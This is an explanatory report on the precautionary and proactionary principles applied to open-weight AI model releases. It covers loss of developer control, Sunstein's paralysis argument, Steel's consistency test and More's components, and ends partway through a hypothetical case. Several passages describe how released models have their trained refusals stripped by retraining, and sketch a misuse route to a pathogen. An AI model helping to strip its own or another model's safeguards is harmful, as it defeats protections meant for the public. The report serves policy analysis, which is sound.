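# Precautionary and proactionary principles in decisions to release open-weight AI models

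## What releasing model weights involves and why it is a decision under uncertainty

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer who publishes those parameters cannot take them back, and nobody can confidently predict what people will do with them. The precautionary and proactionary principles are rules for acting on incomplete evidence, and they give different advice about such releases. Both principles are older than today's AI models, so applying them to weights requires knowing what a release involves.

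### Weights and access to them

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that determine which output it produces for a given input. Developers set these numbers by training the model on many examples, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains in its 2024 report on open model weights. For a large language model, the examples are text, cut into trillions of small units called tokens. The finished weights are stored as files, which anyone who has them can copy.

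Most people use AI without touching such a file. They type into an app, or their software sends requests over an interface (an API), and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several grades of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat apps and APIs, to downloadable weights and then weights published with training data and code. The important distinction for this subject is whether the weights can be downloaded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open model by that feature alone, so the code and data may stay private and a licence may restrict use. The popular label "open source" therefore doesn't fit most open models. Meta's Llama models,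 for instance, came with restrictive licences and without the training code.

Most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin also cites a UK government estimate that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. Some open models run on a personal device, while the largest need specialised hardware and people who can operate it.

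Developers and users have good reasons to want downloadable weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, which an API does not expose. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt the model to their language.

### What the developer gives up

A company that runs its own model can log requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse, and sometimes inspect the reasoning the model writes out before answering. When other people run the model, the company sees none of this by default. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a downloaded model may run: the user's own hardware, a general cloud service, and a hosting service dedicated to AI models. Only the dedicated host normally knows which model it is running, and a developer might persuade it to do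 some monitoring. A hospital that wants to keep patient records private can run the model on its own hardware so that no request leaves the building, but a criminal can hide requests in the same way.

Content filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although some attacks get past them. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that users can trivially disable it, so it mainly protects against accidents and unskilled misuse.

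Releasing weights also removes the developer's power to turn people away. The operator of a closed model can suspend an account, cap requests or ask for proof of identity, whereas someone who runs downloaded weights needs no account with the developer. A licence may forbid fraud or weapons work, but people who intend either will ignore it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes a release as exposing the model to every kind of actor at once, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's own.

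Releasing weights also makes repairs voluntary. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Businesses that built products on the old weights keep the flaw until they update, and someone who finds the flaw useful has no reason to update.

Developers who release weights lose the ability to recall a model more completely than any other control, although takedowns still have some value. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which hinders casual misusers and slows its spread. Very large models also tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are easier to enforce than on home computers. But copies on private disks remain, and their owners can share them. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent,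 a file-sharing protocol that, as NTIA notes, is designed so that no single party can control it.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this protection remains after release because it is part of the weights. But anyone able to change the weights can train the refusals away, which the UK AI Security Institute says is quick and cheap. One person who does this can publish the altered copy for others who could not have made it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports thousands of such copies on Hugging Face. Retraining for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals by accident. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because retraining cannot simply reactivate knowledge the model never acquired, but a user can still supply the missing information in a request.

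A closed model's developer doesn't have full control either. Users talk closed models into forbidden answers, some companies let customers retrain hosted models in ways that override the safeguards, and thieves could steal the weights. But a company that discovers abuse of its closed model can restrict, repair or shut down the service the next day.

A developer can delay the loss of control through a staged release, which means widening access in steps with a decision at each step, but publishing the weights is still permanent. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

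### Permanent releases and permanent harms

The owner of a closed model can release its weights at any time, but once they are released, nobody can make the model closed again. An irreversible release does not necessarily cause harm, and any harm it does cause is not necessarily beyond repair.

OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and cannot recall them, but the release is now close to harmless because newer models are so much more capable that an attacker would gain almost nothing from a copy. A permanent release can also lead to reversible harms, such as a fraud loss that a bank refunds. A closed model, meanwhile, could contribute to permanent harm if it helped someone to kill, since closing that person's account afterwards would not undo the deaths.

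Releasing a model's weights changes how people can stop a harm from happening again. The developer of a closed model can cut off access after a first incident, but with an open model the work falls to others, such as software firms that patch their products, laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and the police. How much it matters that a release is permanent therefore depends on how dangerous the model is and how good those other defences are, and both can change after the release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the US open-model developer Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. The risk can also grow if users find ways to get more capability out of old weights than the developer's testers did. A developer can therefore err by releasing a model too early or by holding it back too long. If it has been too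 cautious, it can still release the model later, though it cannot recover the benefits lost in the meantime, whereas it cannot undo a premature release.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Not knowing what a release will do can mean facing risk, uncertainty or ignorance. *Risk*, in the narrow sense economists have used since Frank Knight's 1921 work, is a situation in which people know the possible outcomes and have reliable probabilities for them, as an insurer does when covering thousands of similar houses against fire. Under *uncertainty* they know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities, and under *ignorance* they don't even have a full list of the outcomes.

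Whether somebody will strip the refusals from a popular new open model is a question of risk, because a developer can safely put the probability close to one. Hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, have appeared, and the thousands made from other models suggest that this is not unusual.

The effect of a very capable open model on computer security is uncertain. Thinking Machines Lab says defenders may use the model to find and patch weaknesses first, or attackers may use it to break into large numbers of unpatched systems. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. This informed opinion has some value, but it isn't a frequency of the kind insurers use, because there is no long series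 of comparable releases to count. Tse and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for open models because estimates of the danger that remains after all precautions depend on whether the model's refusals survive retraining, and the methods for testing this can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

Ignorance is harder to illustrate, because an outcome that someone can name is not quite unknown. The closest example is when people outside the developer merge a published model with other models, connect it to new tools or retrain it on data the developer has never seen. Some of the resulting abilities will be ones that nobody anticipated. A developer cannot assign a probability to a medical use or a weapon that nobody has imagined, so ignorance affects estimates of benefits as much as estimates of dangers.

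A single release decision usually involves all of these, but the dispute is mostly about the parts without known probabilities, so it is reasonable to call the, choice a decision under uncertainty. Waiting for better evidence is of limited help. NTIA observed that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

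### Who has to prove what

When evidence is missing, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce that evidence. The side that bears it loses. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden, so if it proves nothing, the defendant goes free even if the defendant has proved nothing.

Suppose a developer's testers retrain a copy of a newly finished model to bring out its most dangerous abilities, then try it on tasks from biology and computer intrusion. The copy does somewhat better than existing open models on some tasks and no better on others, and the testers cannot tell whether the improvement would help a real attacker. Nobody has shown the model to be dangerous or safe, so the decision depends on the default rule. The developer may publish the weights if the rule allows release until someone shows danger, but must withhold them if the rule requires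 proof of safety first.

Inconclusive results like these may well become normal. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, the developer Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If Krueger is right, a strict demand for proof of safety would ban every model it covers. Under a strict demand for proof of danger, given NTIA's point about timing, the proof may come after the weights have already spread widely.

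A release rule can set different defaults for different models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek allows the release of models less capable than the strongest existing open model, but withholds the weights of models at the global frontier unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin.

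Part of the difficulty is that DeepSeek chose that rule for itself. Özcan and colleagues complain that release decisions rest solely on developers' judgement, with no shared standards, and they call each new release an "uncontrolled experiment on the public". The phrase is polemical and overlooks the many people who benefit from open models, also without having been consulted, but it is correct that the public is exposed to the risks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), these risks spread internationally and irreversibly once the weights are released, so they reach people in countries that had no say in the decision.

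The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proven it. It comes from environmental law, where governments had to make decisions about pollution before scientists had established its effects.

The philosopher Max More formulated the proactionary principle in the 2000s. The principle makes freedom to innovate the default, and under it, people who propose restrictions must justify them. It comes from the transhumanist debate on biotechnology, in which More and others opposed calls to limit the use of technology to enhance human bodies and minds.

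People who argue about open weights already take precautionary and proactionary positions, usually without using those terms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that a developer must not release a model if it cannot do so safely. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater danger at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. Each position puts the burden of proof on the other side, but for the most capable models the evidence may not exist at the time of the decision. Which default fits a permanent release whose uncertain effects fall on people who did not choose it?

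## The precautionary principle and the objection that it forbids every choice

The precautionary principle is a response to cases like that of asbestos. For years regulators disregarded the possible link between asbestos and lung disease because nobody had proven it. By the time the proof came, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Supporters of the principle disagree about how much restraint it requires, and critics of the strictest versions object that they forbid every choice, including restraint.

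### Two wordings of the principle

A forerunner of the principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, shaped German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. Variants then appeared in at least fourteen international documents, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) by Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and the principle's best-known critic.

The most familiar wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protective steps.

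A 1998 meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers, labour activists and environmentalists in Racine, Wisconsin, produced the Wingspread statement. When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", the statement calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

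Wingspread is stronger in several ways. It applies to any harm to health or the environment, while Rio applies only to serious or irreversible damage. Rio calls only for cost-effective measures, but Wingspread sets no limit on cost. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains that a version without such a limit can require cautious choices that a standard cost-benefit analysis would reject. Wingspread also moves the burden of proof to whoever wants to act, while Rio leaves it where it was and only removes one excuse for delay.

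Sunstein points out that the size of that burden depends on what the proponent has to show. A developer would find it difficult but possible to show that its weights add little to what criminals can already do, and impossible to show that nobody will ever misuse them.

In this report's terms, Rio is a weak version of the principle, under which lack of proof is no reason to postpone protection. Wingspread is a strong version, under which people must restrict the activity until its proponent shows that it is safe. There are positions in between. Sunstein reports a classification by the legal scholar Richard Stewart that fits weight releases well. Stewart's mildest version lets a regulator act without proof of danger. The second adds a margin of safety, so a regulator might allow the release only of models that score well below the level at which testers begin to see dangerous abilities. The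 third requires the best available safeguards unless the developer can show that the release poses no appreciable risk. The strictest prohibits the release unless the developer can show this.

### Filling in the principle for a weight release

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson described a structure that most wordings of the principle share. Each has a harm condition (how bad the possible outcome must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a remedy (what to do when both conditions hold). Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), builds his defence of the principle on the same parts. Filled in for the release of a model's weights, the template gives quite different rules:

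| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | The release could cause serious or irreversible harm, such as many deaths | The release could harm people's health or safety |
| Knowledge condition | Credible evidence points to the danger, though nobody has proven it | Someone can describe a scientifically plausible way for the harm to happen |
| Remedy | Lack of proof is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection | The developer withholds the weights until it shows that the release is safe |

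The weak and strong versions lead to different decisions for the developer whose testers retrained a copy of a new model and got ambiguous results in biology and computer intrusion. Under the weak version, the developer can't use the ambiguity to justify taking no precautions. It might pay for another round of tests with working biologists, or first offer the model through an API for some months. If the burden of such steps is small compared with the harm they might prevent, the developer should take them, and it may still publish the model afterwards. Under the strong version, the developer can't release the model, because the ambiguous results don't show that it is safe.

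A rule-maker can adjust each part of the template separately, for example by requiring a very grave harm but accepting thin evidence for it. Either condition can be too loose or too strict. If both are very easy to satisfy, the rule covers laptops and search engines, because they also help criminals. If the knowledge condition demands near certainty, the rule takes effect too late, as happened with asbestos.

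### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein does not object to the weak version of the precautionary principle, which he calls a truism. He still finds it useful because some people demand certainty before they will pay for protection. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem.

His target is the strong version. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. The only filter is a low threshold of scientific plausibility, so that one person's unsupported alarm isn't enough. Laid out in steps, his argument runs as follows:

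1. Strong precaution forbids any step that creates a risk of harm, unless someone shows that the step is safe.
2. Inaction, which lets an uncertain activity go ahead, creates a risk of harm.
3. Restricting the activity creates a risk of harm too, because people lose its benefits, switch to substitutes or become poorer.
4. Every measure in between leaves some of these risks in place.
5. Nobody can show that any of these options is safe.
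6. Strong precaution therefore forbids all of them, and since people have to choose one, it gives them no guidance.

Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, argues that the precautionary principle recommends nothing, because it "condemns the very steps that it requires". This differs from the usual complaint that precaution costs too much, because people who make that complaint accept that the principle recommends something.

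Nuclear power is one of Sunstein's examples. A reactor might have a catastrophic accident, so strong precaution seems to call for a ban. But a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The ban therefore also risks serious harm, so strong precaution forbids it too. Sunstein acknowledges that a country could try to avoid both dangers with solar power, though in 2003 he saw problems with its feasibility and expense. Strong precaution is most paralyzing when every available option is dangerous, and a new option can ease the paralysis.

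A restriction can do harm through lost benefits alone. For example, requiring long testing of medicines keeps some dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them.

The expense of a regulation can also do harm, at least on some estimates. In 2001 the US government was considering a cut in the permitted arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would cost more than $200 million a year and save somewhere between 5 and 112 lives a year. Some researchers believe that regulatory spending causes deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people are less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million spent and one for every $15 million. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002), a shorter version of the argument, mentions a figure of $50 million. At these rates, spending $200 million would cause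 roughly 28, 13 or 4 deaths. The arsenic rule would save far more people than it killed on any of these estimates if it saved 112 a year, but it might kill more than it saved if it saved only 5. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these numbers. He needs only the claim that reasonable people believe spending can cause deaths, since strong precaution accepts speculative evidence.

A defender might dispute the third step. The Wingspread statement refers to activities and their proponents, and a ban is arguably not an activity, so the principle would not apply to it. This reading avoids the paralysis, but it counts a patient poisoned by a bad drug and ignores one who died because a regulator delayed a good drug. It is hard to see why a principle meant to protect health should treat them differently.

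### Why people overlook the other risks

Even if strong precaution forbids everything, many people find it helpful. Sunstein argues that this is because they see only some of the risks, which he attributes to five habits of thought.

One is *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining its equivalent. In experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug or a pair of binoculars valued it far more than people who had not. People see a new danger as a loss from the present state, whereas the benefits that a restriction prevents are gains they never had. The victim of a fraud committed with an open model can complain, but if an outside researcher fails to make a discovery because the weights were unavailable, probably nobody notices, not even the researcher.

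Loss aversion often goes with a *belief that nature is benevolent*, which makes human intervention seem like the main source of danger. Sunstein cites an estimate that only 25 of the 1,265 yearly cancer deaths from ionising radiation in England came from human sources. This belief is the least relevant to AI, since people don't think of closed models as natural. The closest parallel is the assumption that the world is safe as long as developers release nothing new.

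The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. A widely reported attack that used an open model would probably have a similar effect on opinion about open weights. The gradual growth of one company's influence would be much harder to picture.

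*Probability neglect* goes further, because frightened people may stop asking how likely the outcome is. In one experiment, the median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. Other participants, who imagined a painful but harmless electric shock, would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. Someone who pictures a terrorist with a home-made virus may likewise react in much the same way to a remote possibility as to a likely one.

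Sunstein considers *system neglect* the broadest of the five. People change one part of a situation and forget that other parts will respond. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had participants run a computer-simulated region, and many caused disasters, for example by adding cattle without anticipating that the herds would overgraze the land. Similarly, parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from schools, although a child was less likely to get cancer from the insulation than to be struck by lightning. The parents changed their minds once the work closed the schools for weeks. With open weights, people may support a domestic ban without considering which models users would download instead.

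These findings explain how people can misjudge a risk, but they don't establish which risk is larger, and a frightened person may be right. The same biases can also favour release. A company that has built its products on open models would experience a restriction as a loss and could easily think of examples of the models' usefulness. Sunstein concedes that people are often unrealistically optimistic and neglect dangers that lie some years ahead. Supporters of release and supporters of restraint can each accuse the other side of bias, but they still have to examine the risks to determine who is right.

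### The risks of releasing and of withholding

The paralysis argument applies to open-weight release only if withholding weights also creates risks. The table lists plausible harms from releasing and withholding weights. These harms differ in likelihood and severity.

| Risks of releasing the weights | Risks of withholding the weights |
|---|---|
| Criminals or hostile states strip the refusals and use the model for fraud, computer intrusion or weapons work | Defenders cannot adapt the model and run it privately to find weaknesses in their own systems |
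| The developer cannot recall the model after a first incident | A few companies control the most capable systems and decide who may use them |
| The developer cannot repair flaws in copies that other people run | Outside researchers cannot examine the model's internal workings, so some flaws stay hidden for longer |
| Users bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed | Users come to depend on foreign open models, whose developers may be less careful or answer to a rival government |
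| People in countries that had no say in the decision bear part of the harm | Hospitals that must keep records on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages, go without the benefits |

Dependence on foreign models plays the same role here as coal does in Sunstein's nuclear example. The leading open models Hedlin lists are Chinese, so if an American developer withholds its weights, some would-be users will download a Chinese model instead. It isn't clear that this would make anyone less safe, but it plausibly could, and a plausible risk is enough to trigger the strong precautionary principle.

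Sunstein's argument succeeds against the strong version from the template. A regulator applying that version must forbid releasing the model, because release could plausibly harm people's health or safety. The regulator must also forbid withholding it, because that could plausibly cause such harm too, for instance if a hospital missed diagnoses that the model would have caught. The rule forbids staged release as well, because the early stages delay the benefits and the last one brings all the dangers of publication.

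The regulator could avoid the contradiction by considering only misuse, and many actual policies work this way. According to Sunstein, no country can be precautionary about every risk, so each is precautionary about some and relaxed about others. When he wrote, Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease. A government that is very careful about misuse of open models may be less careful about depending on foreign ones. That may be a sensible choice, but the government needs a reason for it other than strong precaution.

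The importance of each entry in the table also depends on who is deciding. When several similar open models are already available, one developer does little to concentrate power by withholding another, and little to help criminals by releasing it. A release's *marginal risk* is the harm it adds to what is already possible with existing models and other tools. Withholding a model has marginal effects too. A law that kept every highly capable model closed would have a much larger effect on both the concentration of power and the help available to criminals, so an argument against such a law does not necessarily apply to one company's decision to wait.

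### What weak versions and plausibility thresholds can settle

The easiest reply to Sunstein is to defend only weak precaution, under which lack of proof is no excuse for delaying protection. He accepts that this avoids the paralysis because it doesn't forbid any option. But it leaves most of the decision open. A developer who follows this principle still has to decide whether to publish this month, publish after another six months of tests, or not publish at all.

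A precautionary text that looks weak may also turn out to be strict. Sunstein (2010), in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, makes this point about the environmental charter in France's constitution. The charter tells public authorities to assess the risks and adopt "provisional and proportionate" measures where environmental damage could be grave and irreversible. This could mean that authorities should balance carefully, taking cheap precautions but declining expensive ones against highly speculative dangers. It could also mean that they must act to remove the danger for as long as grave damage remains possible. A rule on model releases with similar wording would have the same ambiguity. One official might let a developer publish after a short delay, while another might renew a provisional hold every year because nobody had ruled out a disaster.

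To make weak precaution more useful, Sunstein suggests that regulators match the strength of their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This works well for a model available only through an API, because the developer can tighten the controls as evidence comes in. It works less well for downloadable weights, because the regulator would have to choose the controls before publication, when much of the evidence is still missing.

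Another reply is to count only harms that meet a minimum standard of plausibility. Sunstein's strong version already includes such a threshold, but a very low one. Raising it would remove far-fetched dangers, such as a small translation model taking over a power grid, but would leave plausible harms on both sides. Releasing a model could help people break into computers, and withholding it could increase dependence on foreign models. A threshold high enough to exclude the risks of withholding would probably also exclude several risks of releasing. A regulator therefore has to distinguish graver harms from lesser ones as well.

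Some defenders of precaution argue that officials tend to neglect distant dangers, so a principle that exaggerates those dangers may bring their decisions closer to the right ones. The argument has some force for open weights, because a developer gains attention and users as soon as it publishes a model, while the harm may come years later and fall on strangers. Sunstein grants that the principle sometimes does good in this way, but he replies that people who lose out from precaution, such as the possible beneficiaries of genetically modified food, may be just as easy to neglect. Speakers of a language that large AI companies ignore are in a similar position, since they may not know which models they could have adapted.

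Other defenders value precaution because it protects the vulnerable. Sunstein accepts the aim but doubts that the principle reliably serves it. He cites European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen that can contaminate nuts and grain. Analysts expected the limits to prevent one death a year in the European Union, while World Bank economists expected African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the Union to fall by 64 per cent. Withholding weights could likewise protect people in rich countries while harming people in poor ones who cannot afford a commercial service. Withholding them could also protect the poor, if they live with the least secure computer systems and the weakest hospitals. A regulator cannot determine from the precautionary principle alone which of these effects is larger.

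These objections do not show that people should give up the principle altogether. *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (Ahteensuu, 2007) argues the same about the charges of vagueness, incoherence and harmful side effects. The charge of incoherence applies to only some versions of the principle, so a defender needs a way to tell which ones.

### Steel's consistency test

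Steel thinks that earlier defenders never properly answered the dilemma that the principle is empty when weak and self-defeating when strong. He proposes testing each version on its own remedy. Once the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy are specified, the test is whether the remedy itself meets those two conditions. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a version must not recommend against the precaution that it recommends, a requirement Steel calls *consistency*. He also requires *efficiency*, meaning that a version must prefer less costly precautions to more costly ones. Different situations may call for different versions, as long as each meets both requirements.

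The strong version in the template fails because it forbids withholding a model as well as releasing it. Its harm condition covers any harm to health or safety, its knowledge condition requires only a plausible account of how the harm could occur, and withholding meets both. On Steel's view, the right response is to use a different version of the principle.

He gives an example of a version with a much higher harm condition, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe. We can apply this version to model weights by defining a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people, and the remedy as the developer keeping one new model behind its own API for a year.

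This version of the principle requires no precaution for the release of GPT-2, because nobody can describe a believable route from its weights to a million deaths. With a much more capable model, a small group might download the weights, strip out the refusals, and use the model's help to make and spread a dangerous pathogen. The early steps are well supported, because people already strip the refusals from popular models. The later steps are less certain, since the group would still need materials and laboratory skill. If tests show that the model gives real help with the hardest steps, beyond what existing open models give, the mechanism is plausible and the release meets both conditions. If it gives no such help, the release adds little to the existing danger.

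The same test applies to withholding. Could keeping this one model behind an API for a year plausibly lead to a million deaths? Defenders might lack a tool they need to stop a major attack, but most of them could still use the model through the API. The developer might use its exclusive control to gain dangerous political power, but that would take far more than a one-year hold on one model's weights, particularly while rival companies had similar models. Users might turn to a foreign model with weaker safeguards, but attackers could have downloaded that model anyway. Because each of these stories fails at some step, withholding doesn't meet the conditions that the release meets, and the precaution passes the test.

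The result changes if the remedy is a permanent, worldwide ban on open weights for all highly capable models. A few companies or governments might then control the most powerful systems for decades, with little outside scrutiny. Governments without effective checks on their power killed millions of people in the twentieth century, so concentrated control could plausibly lead to catastrophe. The path is long and uncertain, and a defender of the ban could argue that there is better evidence for a catastrophe caused by a pathogen. But the defender would have to make that argument and apply the same standard of evidence to both risks. A narrow, temporary precaution passes Steel's test much more easily than a broad, permanent one.

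Efficiency narrows the choice further. Suppose the developer could remove the same danger by leaving certain biological data out of the training set, which might make it unnecessary to withhold the weights at all. Or suppose it could let vetted researchers examine the weights on its own machines during the year, which would keep the weights private but reduce the loss of outside scrutiny. If these measures protect people equally well with fewer drawbacks, the version has to recommend them over complete secrecy.

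A version that passes the test doesn't contradict itself, but it may still be a bad rule. Suppose hospitals could have used the withheld model on their own machines to save a thousand patients during the year. This version ignores those deaths because they fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Sunstein's complaint about people who look at only some of the risks would apply again. He also predicted this kind of repair, and thought it would make the principle less distinctive and increasingly similar to the ordinary weighing of benefits and costs.

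He is partly right. Someone has to set the threshold for catastrophe and decide how long a developer must wait, and both are hard to do sensibly without comparing harms. But Steel's version, unlike ordinary weighing, can justify restraint when nobody can give a probability for the disaster. It is still disputed whether such a rule can meet every reasonable standard of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends an argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that it cannot.

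### Sunstein on artificial intelligence

Sunstein has since applied his views to AI in general, though not to the release of weights. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he accepts that regulators sometimes face uncertainty in Knight's sense. He asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within fifty years, considers answers from 10 to 60 per cent, and sees no basis for choosing among them.

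For some cases he recommends *breakeven analysis*, which compares the range of possible costs with the range of possible benefits. If a use of AI would cost $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The method could settle whether to release a small open model whose dangers people already understand from similar models. It fails if the costs and benefits both range from nothing to something enormous, as they may well do in estimates for the most capable open models.

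Sunstein warns that a society that eliminated every worst case associated with AI would also lose "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. But he accepts strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more, even if people then take too many precautions. A writer in Lawfare is more willing to make such caution a general policy for AI, and favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

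This is less of a reversal than it may seem. In 2003 Sunstein already thought that unlikely catastrophes deserved serious attention and that a small chance of disaster could justify large expense. He rejected, and still rejects, the idea that a regulator can justify a decision by identifying one danger and invoking the principle. Applied to model weights, his position would allow a regulator to hold back a particular model only after comparing the risks of releasing it with the risks of withholding it.

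The paralysis argument does not support release by default either. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wanted to replace precaution with a principle of resilience, on the grounds that nature and society can absorb even strong shocks. Sunstein rejected this too, because not all systems are resilient, and only the facts of the case can show which ones are. Software firms may patch their products quickly after an open model exposes a weakness, while a hospital with old equipment may remain vulnerable for years. Someone who always favours release has to assume that the hospital can absorb the shock as well.

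## The proactionary principle and what it says about open weights

Max More's proactionary principle supplies a default for cases in which the evidence is insufficient, whereas Sunstein's work doesn't. The principle contains more conditions than its presumption in favour of innovation suggests. Most favour publishing a model's weights, but a few give a developer reason to wait.

### From a summit to a book chapter

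In 2004 the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that More had co-founded, held the Vital Progress Summit. The keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who works on reversing ageing. They wanted an alternative to the precautionary principle because they thought it obstructed technologies people needed to cure disease and feed a growing population. More drew on their discussions to write *The Proactionary Principle*, in which he drafted seven factors for anyone considering a restriction. He began by placing the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, and he has kept it there in every later version.

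More revised the draft twice in 2005. The July version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), listed ten component principles, although the text said there were nine. The new ones concerned procedure, such as hearing the people affected and reviewing the decision later. In November he posted an "almost-final" text, also called *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005), to a transhumanist mailing list. It still had ten components, because he had merged two overlapping ones about priorities and added one about respecting people's different values.

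By the time of his chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), More had reduced the principle's ten components to five "Pro-Actions" and moved the burden of proof into a preamble. He also added that those responsible for harm should pay for it promptly, and that organisations should keep tracking a technology after its launch, especially if it is a drug or a complex software system. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) noted that no official policy cited the proactionary principle, although the European Union had adopted the precautionary principle.

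More's case against precaution largely overlaps with Sunstein's, but he adds an argument from legal tradition. Common law holds people liable for the injuries they cause, and the more foreseeable the risk was, the greater their liability. Strong precaution instead stops people before they act, like an injunction that no court has reviewed.

He also argues that the precautionary principle, applied literally, would have blocked aeroplanes, aspirin and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. This argument is one-sided because it considers only technologies that turned out well. A demand for proof of safety would also have blocked asbestos, and many people would have lived longer. Although More distinguishes weak wordings of the principle from strong ones, he condemns them all, but several of his objections hardly apply to a weak version such as the Rio Declaration's.

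### The ten components

The November 2005 text is the most detailed statement of the individual rules.

| Component | What decision-makers must do |
|---|---|
| Guard the freedom to innovate | Place the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions |
| Use objective methods | Forecast openly from the available science, and have disinterested experts check the work |
| Be comprehensive | Count the benefits lost by abandoning a technology, and the risks of its substitutes |
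| Be open | Consider the interests of everyone the decision may affect, and let them contribute |
| Simplify | Use methods no more complex than necessary |
| Prioritize and triage | Put human life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and irreversible or persistent effects before passing ones |
| Apply measures proportionally | Consider restrictions only if the possible harm has both significant probability and severity |
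| Respect tradeoffs | Let people make their own tradeoffs where feasible |
| Treat symmetrically | Judge technological and natural risks on the same basis |
| Renew and refresh | Set a trigger for reviewing the decision when conditions may have changed |

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would work for model weights. Suppose a company has trained Heron, a model that finds and repairs faults in old software. Small hospitals and water companies in dozens of countries want to run it on their own machines, because they can't afford a commercial service or aren't allowed to send their code elsewhere. The company's testers remove the refusal behavior from a copy and have it attack twenty practice networks. It breaks into nine, while the best existing open model breaks into six. Nobody knows whether that difference would matter against real defenders. A regulator proposes that the company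 offer Heron only through an API for one year.

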